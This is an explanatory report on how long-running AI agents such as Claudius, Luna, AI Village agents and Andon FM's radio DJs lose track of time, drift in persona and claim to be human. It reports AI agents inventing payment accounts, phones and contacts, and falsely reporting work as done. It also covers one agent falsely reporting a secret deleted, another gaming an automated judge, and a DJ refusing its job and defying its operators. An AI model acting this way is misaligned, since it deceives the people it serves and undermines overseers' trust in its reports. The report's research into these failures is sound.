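An agent that runs a shop also has to act on its plans at the right time, often while doing something else. *TriggerBench* (2026) found that models could retrieve information from 100,000 tokens of text almost perfectly when asked, but did much worse when they had to act on a cue without being asked.

Liu and Gabriel (2026), in *PM-Bench*, tested whether reminders help. Their agents go through a simulated week of 80 steps with 81 deferred tasks, such as taking medicine at 21:00 or booking an appointment when a slot opens. The clock, the inbox and other sources stay hidden until the agent queries them. The score, called F1, penalises both missed tasks and actions at the wrong time:

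F1 = 2 × correct actions / (2 × correct actions + wrong actions + missed actions)

The best of eight setups let the agent switch on its own periodic reminders to check the hidden sources. It averaged 65.1% across models, though the paper's abstract attributes this figure to a single GPT-5.4 agent. A running to-do list came second with 62.8% and led to the fewest wrong actions among the competitive setups. Forced reminders every 30 simulated minutes worked best for getting agents to follow changes of plan, but the overall score fell to 57.8% because the agents also did many things that weren't due. Even with these reminders, agents completed only 15.8% of the tasks that depended on hidden sources other than the clock.

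### How long a job takes

Agents also misjudge durations. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), some negotiating agents received only the total time available, while others also received the time remaining at each turn. The updates changed the outcomes, which suggests that agents without them were not keeping track of time.

In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked recent models to work on tasks for a set period, from about a minute to 60 hours. All the models could check a clock. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of its runs, compared with 39% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 4% for Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Fable had 75 seconds for one question but thought for ten minutes before it first checked the clock, and then wrote that it was pacing itself against the time limit. It answered after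 15 minutes. When given 16 times as long for the same task, Astra worked about 12 times as long and Fable only about twice as long.

In 14 of the 158 Astra runs that Ofengenden and Andriushchenko could classify, the agent appeared to finish early and then deliberately slept until the set period was over. Astra was much worse at predicting how long a task would take when nobody set a period than it was at keeping to a set one. Its forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 2.9, and were more often too high than too low.

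Agents were much better at estimating how long a finished job had taken, if they could read its record. With the full session available, Sol's estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.07. When the researchers removed timestamps and other clues about time, the factor rose to 5.4 for Sol and about 2.6 for the other two models. Short exam questions accounted for most of the error for Sol and Astra, and with those questions excluded, all three models were off by a factor of two or less. The agents evidently read the duration from the log. An agent that runs for weeks could lose that evidence at its next compaction if the summary keeps the events but leaves out when they happened.

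## Why do agents report meetings, people and results that never existed?

An agent that can't find a duration in its log will usually guess one. Agents have also filled gaps with invented payment details, phone calls and finished work, and stated most of them as plainly as the surrounding facts.

### Things that come with the job

Claudius took payments through Venmo, a payment app, so it needed to give customers an account name. For a time, it gave them the name of an account it had made up. The part of its instructions that Anthropic published contains an email address, two street addresses and an opening balance, but no payment account. The real account may have been listed elsewhere in the instructions or in the agent's notes.

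In the AI Village, o3 invented much of what an event organiser would normally have. In spring 2025 the agents decided to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person, and o3 took on finding a venue. According to AI Village's *The Story of the World's First AI-Organized Event*, o3 worked from a budget that nobody had given it. Claude Sonnet 3.7 negotiated with one venue until it learned that the price, $7,500, exceeded even the imaginary budget. When the agents decided that someone had to phone a library, o3 claimed to have a phone. It also mentioned the list of 93 contacts and a "personal alumni slack", a chat group that did not exist.

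o3 could have handled the lack of a phone without inventing one. Claude Opus 4, in the same position, recognised that it couldn't make the call, and Sonnet 3.7 asked the organisers to make it.

### Orders and conversations

In a phone interview with NBC News several days before Andon Market's grand opening, Luna said it had ordered tea from a particular vendor. NBC's report, quoted in Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store*, mentions the tea order right after saying that Luna lied about its own actions several times in the call. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, also lists false statements by Luna, but it draws on press coverage, so it isn't independent confirmation.

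In an interview with Sherwood News, Luna said tea was one of the shop's stronger sellers, with margins often between 30% and 40%. The shop may have been selling tea by then, or Luna may have been repeating something it had made up earlier. In the same answer, it said that a tungsten cube cost $162, sold for $225 and earned a margin of about 28%, which is correct for those prices. A listener could not have told from the wording which of the two claims to check.

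Claudius similarly reported discussing restocking with "Sarah", an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. Anyone at Andon Labs could refute this at once, but a supplier's customer or a newspaper reader would have found the tea order much harder to check.

### Work reported as done

Claude Opus 4.1 claimed to be winning at Mahjong during a games contest in the AI Village, but it never matched a pair of tiles. Sonnet 3.7 announced a working controller for wheeled robots, although it had run no tests and had no robot. It also reported sending promotional emails and setting up landing pages for its online shop, until a fan wrote to point out that none of this had happened.

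Other false reports describe real actions that did not achieve what the agent said. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, February 2026), twenty researchers tested agents that ran on OpenClaw and had their own email accounts. One researcher emailed a secret to an agent called Ash and then asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it reset its whole email program and reported that the secret was gone. The reset affected only the local copy, and Ash's owner could still see the message in the mailbox on the provider's website.

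Coding agents offer much better data on false work reports, because their logs usually show what they did. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) drew a random sample from real sessions and compared 435 work reports with the logs that preceded them. They found that 162 reports (37%) contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond the evidence. These sessions are much shorter than a shop agent's run, so the figure is only a rough guide to how often a shop agent would misreport its work.

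Yang and colleagues also examined 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. In 69% of them, the agent overstated its success. One agent merged its changes, passed 225 tests and reported that it was done, but it had pushed the work to the wrong repository. Only 13 claims (4%) misstated whether or when an action had happened or what it had changed. Most false reports therefore seem to exaggerate real work, although users may be more likely to notice a feature that doesn't work than a misstatement about how the agent built it.

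### How a guess becomes a record

The inventions probably arise in four steps, which Claudius's payment account illustrates:

1. The role implies a past. The instructions told Claudius that it owned a vending machine business, and an owner normally has a payment account, suppliers and earlier conversations to refer to.
2. The model doesn't have the detail. It may never have existed, it may have left the context window, or the model may have overlooked it.
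3. The model writes a likely continuation. When a customer asks a shopkeeper where to send money, the usual answer is an account name.
4. The answer joins the history. In the next call, the model reads the invented account alongside real sales and emails, with nothing to mark it as a guess. If it gives the same account to another customer, it is now copying its records correctly.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example of the third step. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. A person can catch a guess this way by asking a chatbot the same question in several fresh conversations. But an agent's first answer stays in its history, so its later answers will tend to agree with the first, and a customer who asks twice may take the agreement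 as confirmation.

The fourth step was probably o3's main problem. In *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, Tekofsky describes how o3, starting with an empty memory, got stuck while creating a Twitter account and proposed a made-up name and password as placeholders. When asked for a personal website, it invented a person named Alex Doe. Tekofsky suspects that when o3's memory was later compressed, it kept the placeholders but no longer recorded that they were placeholders. She found that o3 did this far more than the other agents. Her published examples only show o3 creating the placeholders, so what happened to them in memory is partly an inference.

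Nobody has tested the four steps on Claudius or Luna. Researchers could test them with Andon Labs' method of replaying an agent from a saved point in its history. If Claudius named a different account in each replay, it was guessing, but if it named the same wrong one every time, the error was probably already in its history.

### Why training favours a guess

Kalai and colleagues explain false statements of this kind, which researchers call hallucinations, by the two stages of a model's training. In the first stage, the model learns to imitate a large body of text. They prove that a model's error rate at this point has a lower limit:

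error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (valid statements / erroneous statements) − δ

The misclassification rate measures how often the model would make mistakes if someone used it to sort a half-and-half mixture of valid statements and errors. The fraction is the number of possible valid statements divided by the number of possible errors, and δ measures poor calibration, which is normally small after this stage. For a birthday the model has never seen, there is one right date and 364 wrong ones, so the fraction is tiny. The model can't sort such dates any better than chance, so the misclassification rate is about one half. The limit is then close to 100%, so nearly every date the model offers will be wrong.

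Like that unseen birthday, an agent's own past is missing from its training text, which can't include the payment account of a shop that opened after training. But the proof concerns models after the first stage of training, and it allows a model to avoid errors by saying that it doesn't know. An agent can also look things up. The theory therefore explains why Claudius's guess was wrong, but not why Claudius guessed instead of checking or saying that it didn't know.

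Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess when unsure because of how developers grade them in later training and testing. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance scores none. If wrong answers lost a point, guessing would raise the average score only when the model was more than 50% sure. Kalai and colleagues want to change how the main benchmarks are scored, because a few extra tests for hallucination would not outweigh all the others.

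Their paper deals with questions and answers, but graders can reward false work reports similarly. If a grader reads an agent's report without checking the files, a false claim of success gets the same score as a true one. Yang and colleagues cite Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that learned to predict what an agent's tools would return. It began adding assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores from an automated judge without making the predictions more accurate.

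Other researchers emphasise different causes. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises a proof that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs, and evidence that human raters prefer answers that agree with them. That preference could matter for an agent like Luna, which spends much of its time answering people who expect it to have plans and suppliers. The paper also notes that larger models can judge fairly well which of their answers are likely to be right. If so, agents could often flag their guesses, but training gives them little reason to.

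### Three hundred emails

The largest collection of invented dealings comes from two AI Village projects in late 2025. Over two weeks, four Claude agents tried to email charities and games journalists about 300 times. Tekofsky compared the emails with what had happened and read the agents' reasoning and memory. She found false claims in most of the emails, but does not give an exact count. Only a few dozen emails reached anyone, because the agents had also invented most of the addresses.

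The first project was a tool to help people check whether they qualified for benefits. One charity, Heifer International, replied, and it refused twice. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that a polite refusal meant the charity had reviewed the tool, and it told the other agents that this counted as "social proof". Sonnet 4.5 then wrote that Heifer had tested the tool's loading speed, though o3 had done that test. Haiku 4.5 wrote that Heifer had adopted the tool, and Opus 4.1 wrote that the charity was deploying it worldwide.

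Misinformation from a colleague explains only part of this. Opus 4.1 had correctly understood that Heifer had turned it down. Its notes, which the harness included in every call, contained both the refusal and Sonnet 4.5's claim of social proof. Tekofsky calls this doublethink. A simpler possibility is that emails promoting a product usually mention satisfied users, so the claim fitted the email and the refusal didn't.

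The second project, a daily puzzle game, supports that reading, because no colleague had given the agents a misleading claim at the start. Most of their emails were accurate at first but began to include false claims after five to ten messages. Opus 4.1 then wrote that many teachers were using the game, and Sonnet 3.7 added made-up testimonials and user numbers. Sonnet 3.7 had planned to include figures it did not have, and its reasoning at that point contained only the note "User growth/traction metrics to demonstrate relevance".

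Tekofsky calls Gemini 2.5 Pro the most honest agent in the Village so far, partly because all seven of its emails were truthful. Seven is too few for a fair comparison if the Claude agents generally sent five to ten emails before they started including falsehoods. But GPT-5 also sent only seven, and some of them contained invented endorsements.

### When does an invention become a lie?

Tekofsky does not call these statements lies. After the organisers had run 16 models for dozens to hundreds of hours each, she did not think she had seen an agent write in its reasoning that it intended to deceive and then do so. The organisers later found 64 such cases, including fake web addresses and reports of actions that the agents had never taken. Explicit intent to deceive therefore did occur, but rarely enough for regular observers to miss it.

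The 64 cases make up 0.06% of the reasoning summaries that the organisers reviewed. The share of false statements that were lies is probably higher, because most summaries probably accompany no false statement, but nobody has counted how many do. The test also depends on what the model writes down. In its line about user numbers, Sonnet 3.7 did not write that it would invent them, so the email counts as confabulation, though most people would call it lying if a human marketer did the same.

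*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) gave 11 models 200 tasks with obstacles such as broken tools or the wrong source material. The agents typically hid the problem by guessing results or quietly using a different source. The paper judges agents by their actions, so it counts this as deception whatever their reasoning said. By that standard, Opus 4.1's claim to be winning at Mahjong would probably be deception too. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) argues for giving agents impossible tasks, because any reported success must then involve an unintended shortcut. This makes false reports of success easy to spot, but an agent could still make one in good faith after misreading an error message.

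Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* argues that a model generally knows it is guessing. It cites research that looked inside models during hallucinations and found activity associated with deception. This may well be true when a model first makes something up, but it is less plausible when the model repeats it later. When o3 created placeholder data, it knew they were fake. If its compressed memory later listed the data without marking them as fake, o3 had no way of knowing, and repeating them was an honest mistake.

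Intent can therefore change between one call and the next, even when the model repeats the same sentence. A more useful question is whether the truth was in the model's context when it made the claim. Opus 4.1 had the charity's refusal in its context in every call, so its emails are harder to excuse than o3's repeated placeholders. But having the truth in context doesn't prove that a model intended to deceive. For example, the models that told users to prepare for an appointment after noting that it had passed had nothing to gain from the error.

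The Claude agents' errors mostly favoured the agents themselves, which confusion alone would not explain. o3 also announced that it had won a vote on whether it should remain leader, without checking the votes. Sonnet 3.7 counted them and found that nine of the 13 were against o3. But training that rewards reported success could produce such errors without any plan to deceive, so the direction of the errors does not show whether the agents meant to deceive.

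Planned deception seems to be harder for these models. *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* (Tekofsky) describes a game in which the organisers told some agents to sabotage the others in secret. Only Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 fooled the group, and each needed two attempts. GPT-5.1 forgot to carry out its sabotage. The other agents in that game were looking for a saboteur, though, whereas nobody was checking the emails to charities.

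The distinction also affects which remedy would help. Keeping the word "placeholder" next to placeholder data in memory might have prevented many of o3's false claims, but it would have done little for Opus 4.1, whose notes already contained the refusal.

### Whether newer models invent less

The AI Village's organisers think its agents became more truthful during 2025. They removed o3 after it had invented information for months, and they had not seen GPT-5.2 make up a phone or a budget. The improvement was uneven, since two of the four agents behind the 300 emails, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, had been released only weeks or months earlier.

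Evidence from coding agents is also mixed. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 real sessions from September 2024 to April 2026 and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected an agent or objected to its work. Such episodes became less frequent over time, but a growing share of them involved false reports by agents about their own work. That share was 23% over the whole period. False reports could still have become less frequent overall. For example, if episodes fell from 100 to 60 per thousand sessions while the share rose from 20% to 25%, false reports would fall from 20 to 15 per thousand sessions. Tang and colleagues could not compare individual models, and they counted only the problems that developers noticed and mentioned.

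Newer models can help check agents' reports. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the reports and logs from their random sample and asked it to find false or unsupported claims. It caught 60% of them with that request alone. When its instructions were based on the types of false claim the researchers had identified, it caught 87% and raised fewer false alarms. An agent could run the same kind of check on its own reports before sending them, provided its log is complete.

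Doubting the past more can also cause errors. In August 2026 Claude Opus 4.5, by then one of the AI Village's older agents, found messages in its own account asking three people to send money. floomf2653's *When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions* recounts that the agent had written the messages itself but did not remember sending them, and wondered whether someone had hacked it.

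## Why do some agents come to claim that they are human?

Claudius's invented conversation with "Sarah" was the start of a stranger episode. By the next morning, the agent was describing its clothes.

### The night of 31 March 2025

On the afternoon of 31 March, according to Anthropic, Claudius reported discussing restocking plans with Sarah at Andon Labs. When a real Andon Labs employee pointed out that Sarah did not exist, Claudius became "quite irked", in Anthropic's words, and threatened to look for another restocking service. As the exchange continued overnight, Claudius claimed to have gone in person to 742 Evergreen Terrace, the cartoon family's home in *The Simpsons*, to sign its first contract with Andon Labs. It then began to write as if it were a real person.

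On the morning of 1 April, Claudius told customers that it would deliver their products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes or carry anything. Claudius then tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. Its email tool could not send real email, so the team presumably never received the messages.

Eventually Claudius noticed that it was April Fool's Day. Its notes then described a meeting with Anthropic security where it learned that someone had modified it to believe it was a person, as a joke. Neither the meeting nor the joke was real. Claudius gave the baffled employees this explanation, stopped claiming to be a person and went back to running the shop.

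Claudius's instructions described it as "a digital agent" and said that the humans at Andon Labs could do physical work for it at an hourly rate, so it could have asked them to make the delivery. But the same instructions called it the owner of a vending machine and gave it a name, an email address and a home office, and most of that description would suit a person.

Anthropic says that it does not understand what triggered the confusion or how Claudius recovered. It adds that Claudius had discovered some of the deceptive parts of the set-up, such as the use of Slack in place of email. An agent that finds one false statement in its instructions has some reason to doubt the rest, including the statement that it is digital, and to distrust an employee who says that a colleague doesn't exist. This could explain the episode only if Claudius found out about Slack before it began claiming to have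 a body.

One undiagnosed episode shows only that telling an agent it is digital does not guarantee that it will keep describing itself that way. Any explanation of the cause has to rely on the order of events and on research with other models.

### A job that people usually do

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) explains how a model could take on a human identity. If the text a model has to continue opens with a description of a character, the likely continuation is something that character would say, so the model plays the part. But the description is short, and the conversation soon adds to it or overwrites it, which changes the part even if nobody intended that.

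"Role play with large language models" compares this with a game of twenty questions. A human player picks an object at the start and sticks to it, whereas a model only generates answers that are consistent with its earlier ones. If the user regenerates the final answer, the model may name a different object. Similarly, when a model plays a shop owner, it may be undetermined at first whether the owner has a body. Once a message implies that he has one, later messages will tend to agree with it.

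Most characters who say "I" in the training text are human, and the shop owners among them visit suppliers, sign contracts and deliver goods. Claudius also gave a street address from a television series, although its instructions contained two others. The address from the series probably appears in the training text far more often than either of those, which suggests that the training text was a source here too.

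Shanahan and colleagues write that an agent will not play a human if its prompt presents it as an agent based on a language model and its training data explain what that means. Claudius's prompt came close to this by calling it a "digital agent", but Claudius played a human anyway. The theory can accommodate the case, because "digital agent" is vaguer than "language model" and weeks of conversation about the shop may have outweighed one line of the prompt. But because the theory can explain either outcome, it was not much help in predicting this one. The paper also deals with models that have had only the first stage of training, whereas Claude Sonnet 3.7 had been trained further as an assistant.

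*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) applies the idea to assistants. It proposes that a model first learns to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Because the Assistant draws on human characters, the model sometimes plays it as a literal human. The paper's examples include Claudius's blazer and OpenAI's o3, which claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro and to have miscopied a number from the screen. In a milder case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies" when asked why humans crave sugar.

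Anthropic's researchers applied this interpretation to the blazer episode afterwards and did not test it there. Anthropic's shorter summary, *The persona selection model*, says that the company is unsure how complete the explanation is.

The closest thing to a test is *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), which studied the open models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers recorded each model's internal activity while it played many roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, and again while it answered the same questions in its usual character. They subtracted the average activity in one condition from the average in the other to get a direction inside the model, the Assistant Axis, which shows how close the model is to its usual character. They could then push the model along this direction while it was writing.

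Researchers gave the models 50 ordinary roles, such as lawyer or researcher, and asked questions like "What is your name?" Without steering, the models typically accepted the role but still said they were AI. When steered away from the Assistant persona, they more often took on another identity. As an economist, Qwen said it was born in São Paulo. As a debugger, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Gemma rarely claimed to be human and more often took on nonhuman identities, while Llama took on human and nonhuman identities about equally often.

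Qwen's answers look a lot like Claudius's, since both models had a job to do and described themselves as people with a past. But Lu and colleagues weakened the Assistant character by directly altering Qwen's internal activity, so their experiment does not show what could weaken it in a model running a shop.

They also pushed two models that had completed only the first stage of training, this time towards the Assistant. When asked to complete a sentence about their job, these models increasingly described helpful human occupations, such as therapist or consultant. Lu and colleagues conclude that the Assistant is mainly built from helpful human characters and acquires other associations, such as being an AI, in later training. If so, Claudius may not have moved very far from its usual character, since a human shopkeeper who wears a tie and delivers orders in person is still a helpful assistant.

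The training text can therefore explain why a confused agent would claim to be a human rather than, say, a different program, but not why Claudius did so when it did, since it had the same training and the same job all month.

### From Sarah to the blazer

The order of Claudius's claims suggests that being challenged prompted it to describe itself as human. Its claimed conversation with Sarah about restocking could have taken place by email, so it did not imply that Claudius was human. Only after an employee had denied that Sarah existed did Claudius mention going to Evergreen Terrace, a visit only a human could have made. The denial called its past dealings with Andon Labs into question, and the claimed visit was part of those dealings. A person whose account was questioned in this way might reply that they had been there when the contract was signed.

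Claudius may have invented the visit as that kind of reply. Its promise to make a delivery didn't defend an earlier claim, but it makes sense for an agent whose own record shows it travelling to meetings. This explanation seems the most plausible one for the middle of the episode. The goal-drift experiments by Arike and colleagues offer some support, because their models also seemed to continue their own earlier behaviour. It doesn't explain why Claudius invented Sarah, although agents make up colleagues and contacts often enough that this may need no special cause.

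Being contradicted may have added to the confusion in another way. Lu and colleagues simulated 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects and tracked the models' position on the axis. Help with coding and writing kept the models near the Assistant. Conversations about emotional problems or the nature of AI moved them away, as did messages that pressed a model to reflect on its own workings. An employee who asks how a language model can wear a tie is doing something similar. But Claudius had claimed to have visited a house by then, and the objection before that claim was about Sarah, not about what Claudius was.

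The same conversations are evidence against a slow build-up. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since its last reply. Lu and colleagues infer that the latest message matters more than the model's previous position. If Claude works the same way, a customer asking for a price should bring it back to its usual character. That could help explain why a month of shop messages did not produce more episodes like this one, but it makes a confusion that lasted overnight harder to explain, unless most of the messages that night were about the dispute. The conversations were also only 15 turns long, so the finding may not hold over a month in a shop.

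### April Fool's Day

The date probably did not start the episode, although the training text presumably includes many hoaxes from 1 April and an agent that knew the date might have started one of its own. Claudius invented Sarah on the afternoon of 31 March, and it seems to have noticed the date only after it had tried to contact security.

This is a much better explanation for how the episode ended. Claudius had a history in which it was a person, but several employees were telling it that it was not. A prank that had made it believe it was a person would explain both.

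Claudius made up the meeting with security to support this explanation. Its behaviour returned to normal, but its notes contained a false report that someone had altered its beliefs.

Andon Labs' method of replaying an agent from a saved point could help distinguish between some of these explanations. One group of copies would start on the afternoon of 31 March and be told that Sarah did not exist. A second group would be told nothing about her, and a third would be told the same thing as the first, but on a date in May. If only the copies that were contradicted went on to claim to have a body, the best explanation would be that the agent was defending its earlier claim. If the copies in May claimed to be human as often as the first group but took longer to stop, the date would have affected only the recovery.

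### Models that name the wrong maker

Most experiments on identity confusion study a simpler mistake than claiming to be human, where a model gets its own name or developer wrong. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, tested 27 models and found the problem in about 26% of them. In one earlier case they list, Google's Gemini-Pro claimed in Chinese to be Baidu's Wenxin. Li and colleagues concluded that such models were hallucinating. Some people had suspected that the models were copies of the ones they named, but the paper found clear differences between their outputs.

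*Just Ask* (2026) reports that 11 of 41 models (27%) claimed the wrong developer, most often OpenAI. The two studies tested different models in different ways, so the similar percentages don't show that the problem stayed the same between 2024 and 2026.

A model that names the wrong developer is probably repeating a name that was common in its training text, much as Claudius may have repeated typical details of a shop owner's life. Mistakes about identity don't require weeks of operation. Li and colleagues elicited this confusion with questions as short as "Who are you?", and Claude Sonnet 4.5 claimed human ancestors while answering a single question about sugar. Anthropic says the Claudius episode illustrates how unpredictable models are in long-context settings. A long run does give an agent more opportunities to make such a mistake and more time to build on it, but it is unknown whether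 Claudius would have been less likely to make it in its first week.

### Agents that planned to attend

Claude Sonnet 3.7, the model behind Claudius, also ran in the AI Village in spring 2025. AI Village reports that its early agents occasionally mistook themselves for humans and planned events and experiments that they would attend in person.

AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, an account of the story event that the agents organised that June, reports that Sonnet 3.7 named itself Claude Sinclair and that o3 briefly went by Olivia Zhao. These names are weak evidence of confusion, since plenty of software has a human name. The recap also describes o3 insisting that it could make the team's phone calls. This is better evidence, although a digital agent with the right software could make calls too.

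The recap also mentions that the Claude agents tended to hesitate when a website asked them to declare that they were not robots. Yet within a few months of each other, the same model had promised in a different experiment to turn up in person wearing a blazer. Part of the difference may be that the checkbox wording explicitly raises the question of whether the user is a robot, while a customer's request for a delivery does not. By the time employees raised the question with Claudius, its history already contained a night of claims that it was human.

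By late 2025, according to AI Village, agents more often assumed that they were in training or being evaluated. Gemini 3 Pro, which had assumed the date was simulated, also seemed to believe during a chess game that a human was operating its computer and had become slow and needed coffee, though it did not think that it was human itself.

This change might mean that newer models better understand what they are. But AI Village gives no counts, and the agents' goals had also changed. In spring they were organising a gathering in a park, which an agent could imagine attending. Between October and December they built a web game, wrote newsletters and played chess online, so an agent that would have promised to come to the park may have had no occasion to make such a promise.

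## How does an agent's persona change over months of operation?

Claudius claimed to be human for less than a day and then went back to running its shop. Other agents have changed more slowly and stayed changed for months. The longest public record of such slow change comes from Andon FM, whose four stations have broadcast around the clock since December 2025. Their output is mostly speech, so Andon Labs could count how often each station used a phrase, a template or a political name.

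### Four stations with the same prompt

*We let four AIs run radio stations. Here's what happened* (Andon Labs, 2026) describes four radio stations, each run by an AI model. All four models received the same prompt, with instructions to develop their own radio personality, turn a profit and expect to broadcast forever. Each station started with $20, enough for a few songs. The models buy music, schedule shows, take calls, reply to posts on X and search the web for things to talk about. In the first months, they worked in a simple loop of picking a song, queuing it, writing commentary and checking X.

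This prompt makes drift harder to identify than in a shop, because a DJ that settles on a distinctive voice in its first week is doing what the prompt asked. Drift would have to be a later move away from that voice, or a change that no longer fits the job of making radio people want to hear.

Andon Labs also replaced the models during the run, so a station can sound different because its model has changed, its history has changed, or both. The dates help separate these explanations. The record is most detailed for the Gemini station.

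### DJ Gemini and "Stay in the manifest"

Gemini 3 Pro ran a station called Backlink Broadcast from 10 to 17 December. Andon Labs considered it arguably the best of the four DJs that week. Gemini introduced "Here Comes the Sun" with the story of George Harrison writing the song in Eric Clapton's garden while skipping a meeting.

About 96 hours after launch, Gemini 3 Pro began to pair mass tragedies with ironic songs. It described the Bhola cyclone of 1970, which killed an estimated 500,000 people, and then played "Timber" by Pitbull and Kesha, whose chorus has a line about something falling. Its reasoning shows that it chose the song for that line. The station was still running on the same model, so a model swap does not explain the change. The Decoder's *Four AI models ran radio stations for six months* attributes these early broadcasts to Gemini 3.1 Pro, but that model only took over on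 30 April.

On 17 December Andon Labs switched the station to Gemini 3 Flash, and the DJ began to use corporate jargon such as "structural recalibration" and "sound hierarchy". The new model is a likely cause of the jargon, but it can't by itself explain the rise of the catchphrase "Stay in the manifest", which first appeared on 6 January, 20 days after the switch. The DJ was saying it 80 times a day by 10 January and 229 times a day by 14 January, or about once every six minutes.

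By February the DJ's commentaries followed one template, with the same paragraph structure, jargon and sign-off. The DJ rotated through eight show names tied to the time of day, such as "The Operational Manifest" at 5 AM. Andon Labs found the template in roughly 99% of the DJ's output, and The Decoder reports that this continued for 84 days in a row. The station stopped using Gemini 3 Flash on 28 April, and 84 days ending then would have begun on 4 February, which is consistent with the February start.

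A likely cause of the growth is self-conditioning, a model's tendency to continue the patterns in its own earlier output. If the catchphrase appears in 10% of the commentaries in the context window and the model uses it in 15% of new ones, its share of the window will rise, which makes the model even more likely to use it again. The growth stops when the phrase is as common in new commentaries as it is in the context window. For DJ Gemini, that seems to have happened at close to 100%.

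The station's schedule may have helped. The DJ wrote its own show names and kept them in the schedule, so "The Operational Manifest" would have come up every morning even if the previous day's commentary was no longer in the context window. Andon Labs has not published an experiment that separates the effect of the schedule from that of the earlier commentary.

### DJ Claude and the news from Minneapolis

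Claude Haiku 4.5 ran the station Thinking Frequencies through the winter. It first used devotional language for a period, then turned to activism after 8 January 2026, after agents of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, killed Renee Good in Minneapolis. According to The Decoder, it named Good on air, condemned the White House and spent the rest of its budget on protest songs. In one broadcast it described tear gas in the streets of Minneapolis and federal agents clashing with protesters, then played Katy Perry's "Roar", presenting it as a song about refusing to be silent.

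The DJ also took up labour unions, strikes and work-life balance, then decided that working 24 hours a day was inhumane and tried to quit. On 4 March it told listeners in a long broadcast that the system was "designed to keep me performing", and directed them to real immigration justice organisations. Andon Labs sent automated messages of encouragement to keep the station going, but the DJ treated them as orders from an authority and became more defiant.

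The company thinks the choice of cause was probably arbitrary and that other news would have led to a similar result. This is a guess, since there was only one DJ Claude and it saw only one winter's news.

The 4 March broadcast came 55 days after 8 January, and by then the original story had apparently left the DJ's context window. The DJ's own recent commentary most likely kept the activist persona going. A model that reads several days of speeches by a radical broadcaster will tend to write another one, even if the event that prompted the first speech is no longer in its context.

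Two other things could have sustained the persona. DJ Claude could search for news, and immigration enforcement stayed in the news after January, so new stories may have replaced the old one. It had also bought protest songs, which stayed in its music library across context windows and gave it a reason to talk about protest whenever it picked one. Running a copy of DJ Claude with the same news and songs, but with its own commentary removed from the history, could separate these influences. If that copy returned to ordinary radio, the commentary was sustaining the persona.

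DJ Claude's persona lasted for weeks and Claudius's human persona only overnight, possibly because DJ Claude mostly read its own output and search results, while Claudius's customers could bring up a new subject at any time. The two agents also ran on different models, so the comparison is only a rough one.

### DJ Grok and DJ GPT

DJ Grok's broadcasts stopped sounding like radio, but its views did not change. It could not keep its reasoning separate from what it said on air. LaTeX, a notation for typesetting mathematics, appeared in its broadcasts, and one segment consisted only of the word "post". *We let AIs run radio stations*, a discussion started by lukaspetersson of Andon Labs, quotes another segment in which the DJ announced that it had added notes to its UFO comedy hour and read out the ID number of the schedule block. It then gave the time, opened the trivia lines and reported 56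 degrees and clear skies.

Some of this may come from the harness rather than from drift in the persona. If a harness broadcasts the model's working notes, the DJ will sound very strange to listeners even if the persona hasn't changed. The UFO jokes are better evidence of drift, since the DJ kept returning to UFOs in material it had clearly written for listeners.

DJ Grok's weather line is the most quoted example, but its reported duration is doubtful. Andon Labs' post says that DJ Grok reported 56 degrees and clear skies about every three minutes for 84 days straight, which would be some 40,000 reports. That period does not fit the dates the post gives for the station's models. The post also gives a figure of 84 days for DJ Gemini's template, where it does fit the dates, so Andon Labs may have repeated the number for DJ Grok by mistake. DJ Grok evidently repeated the line very often, but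 the 84-day figure is not a reliable measure of how long this lasted.

The station began repeating itself again under a later model, Grok 4.3. In May, listeners heard it introduce "All Blues" by Miles Davis over and over in slightly different voices, and one found it still doing so five hours later. A commenter suspected that the system prompt had dropped out of the context window, and lukaspetersson blamed the model, but neither offered logs.

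DJ GPT, on the station OpenAIR, kept a steady persona. It mentioned producers and release years, and wrote slow prose that Andon Labs compared to short stories. It named real political entities an average of 1.3 times a day and never more than 11 times in one day, while each of the other stations passed 100 on several days. Such mentions could come from either reading the news or campaigning, but DJ GPT did little of either.

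DJ GPT also had the most varied vocabulary. The Decoder reports that its type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, was 35%, well above those of the other three. This ratio falls as a text gets longer, because common words recur, so the comparison is only fair if Andon Labs used samples of equal length.

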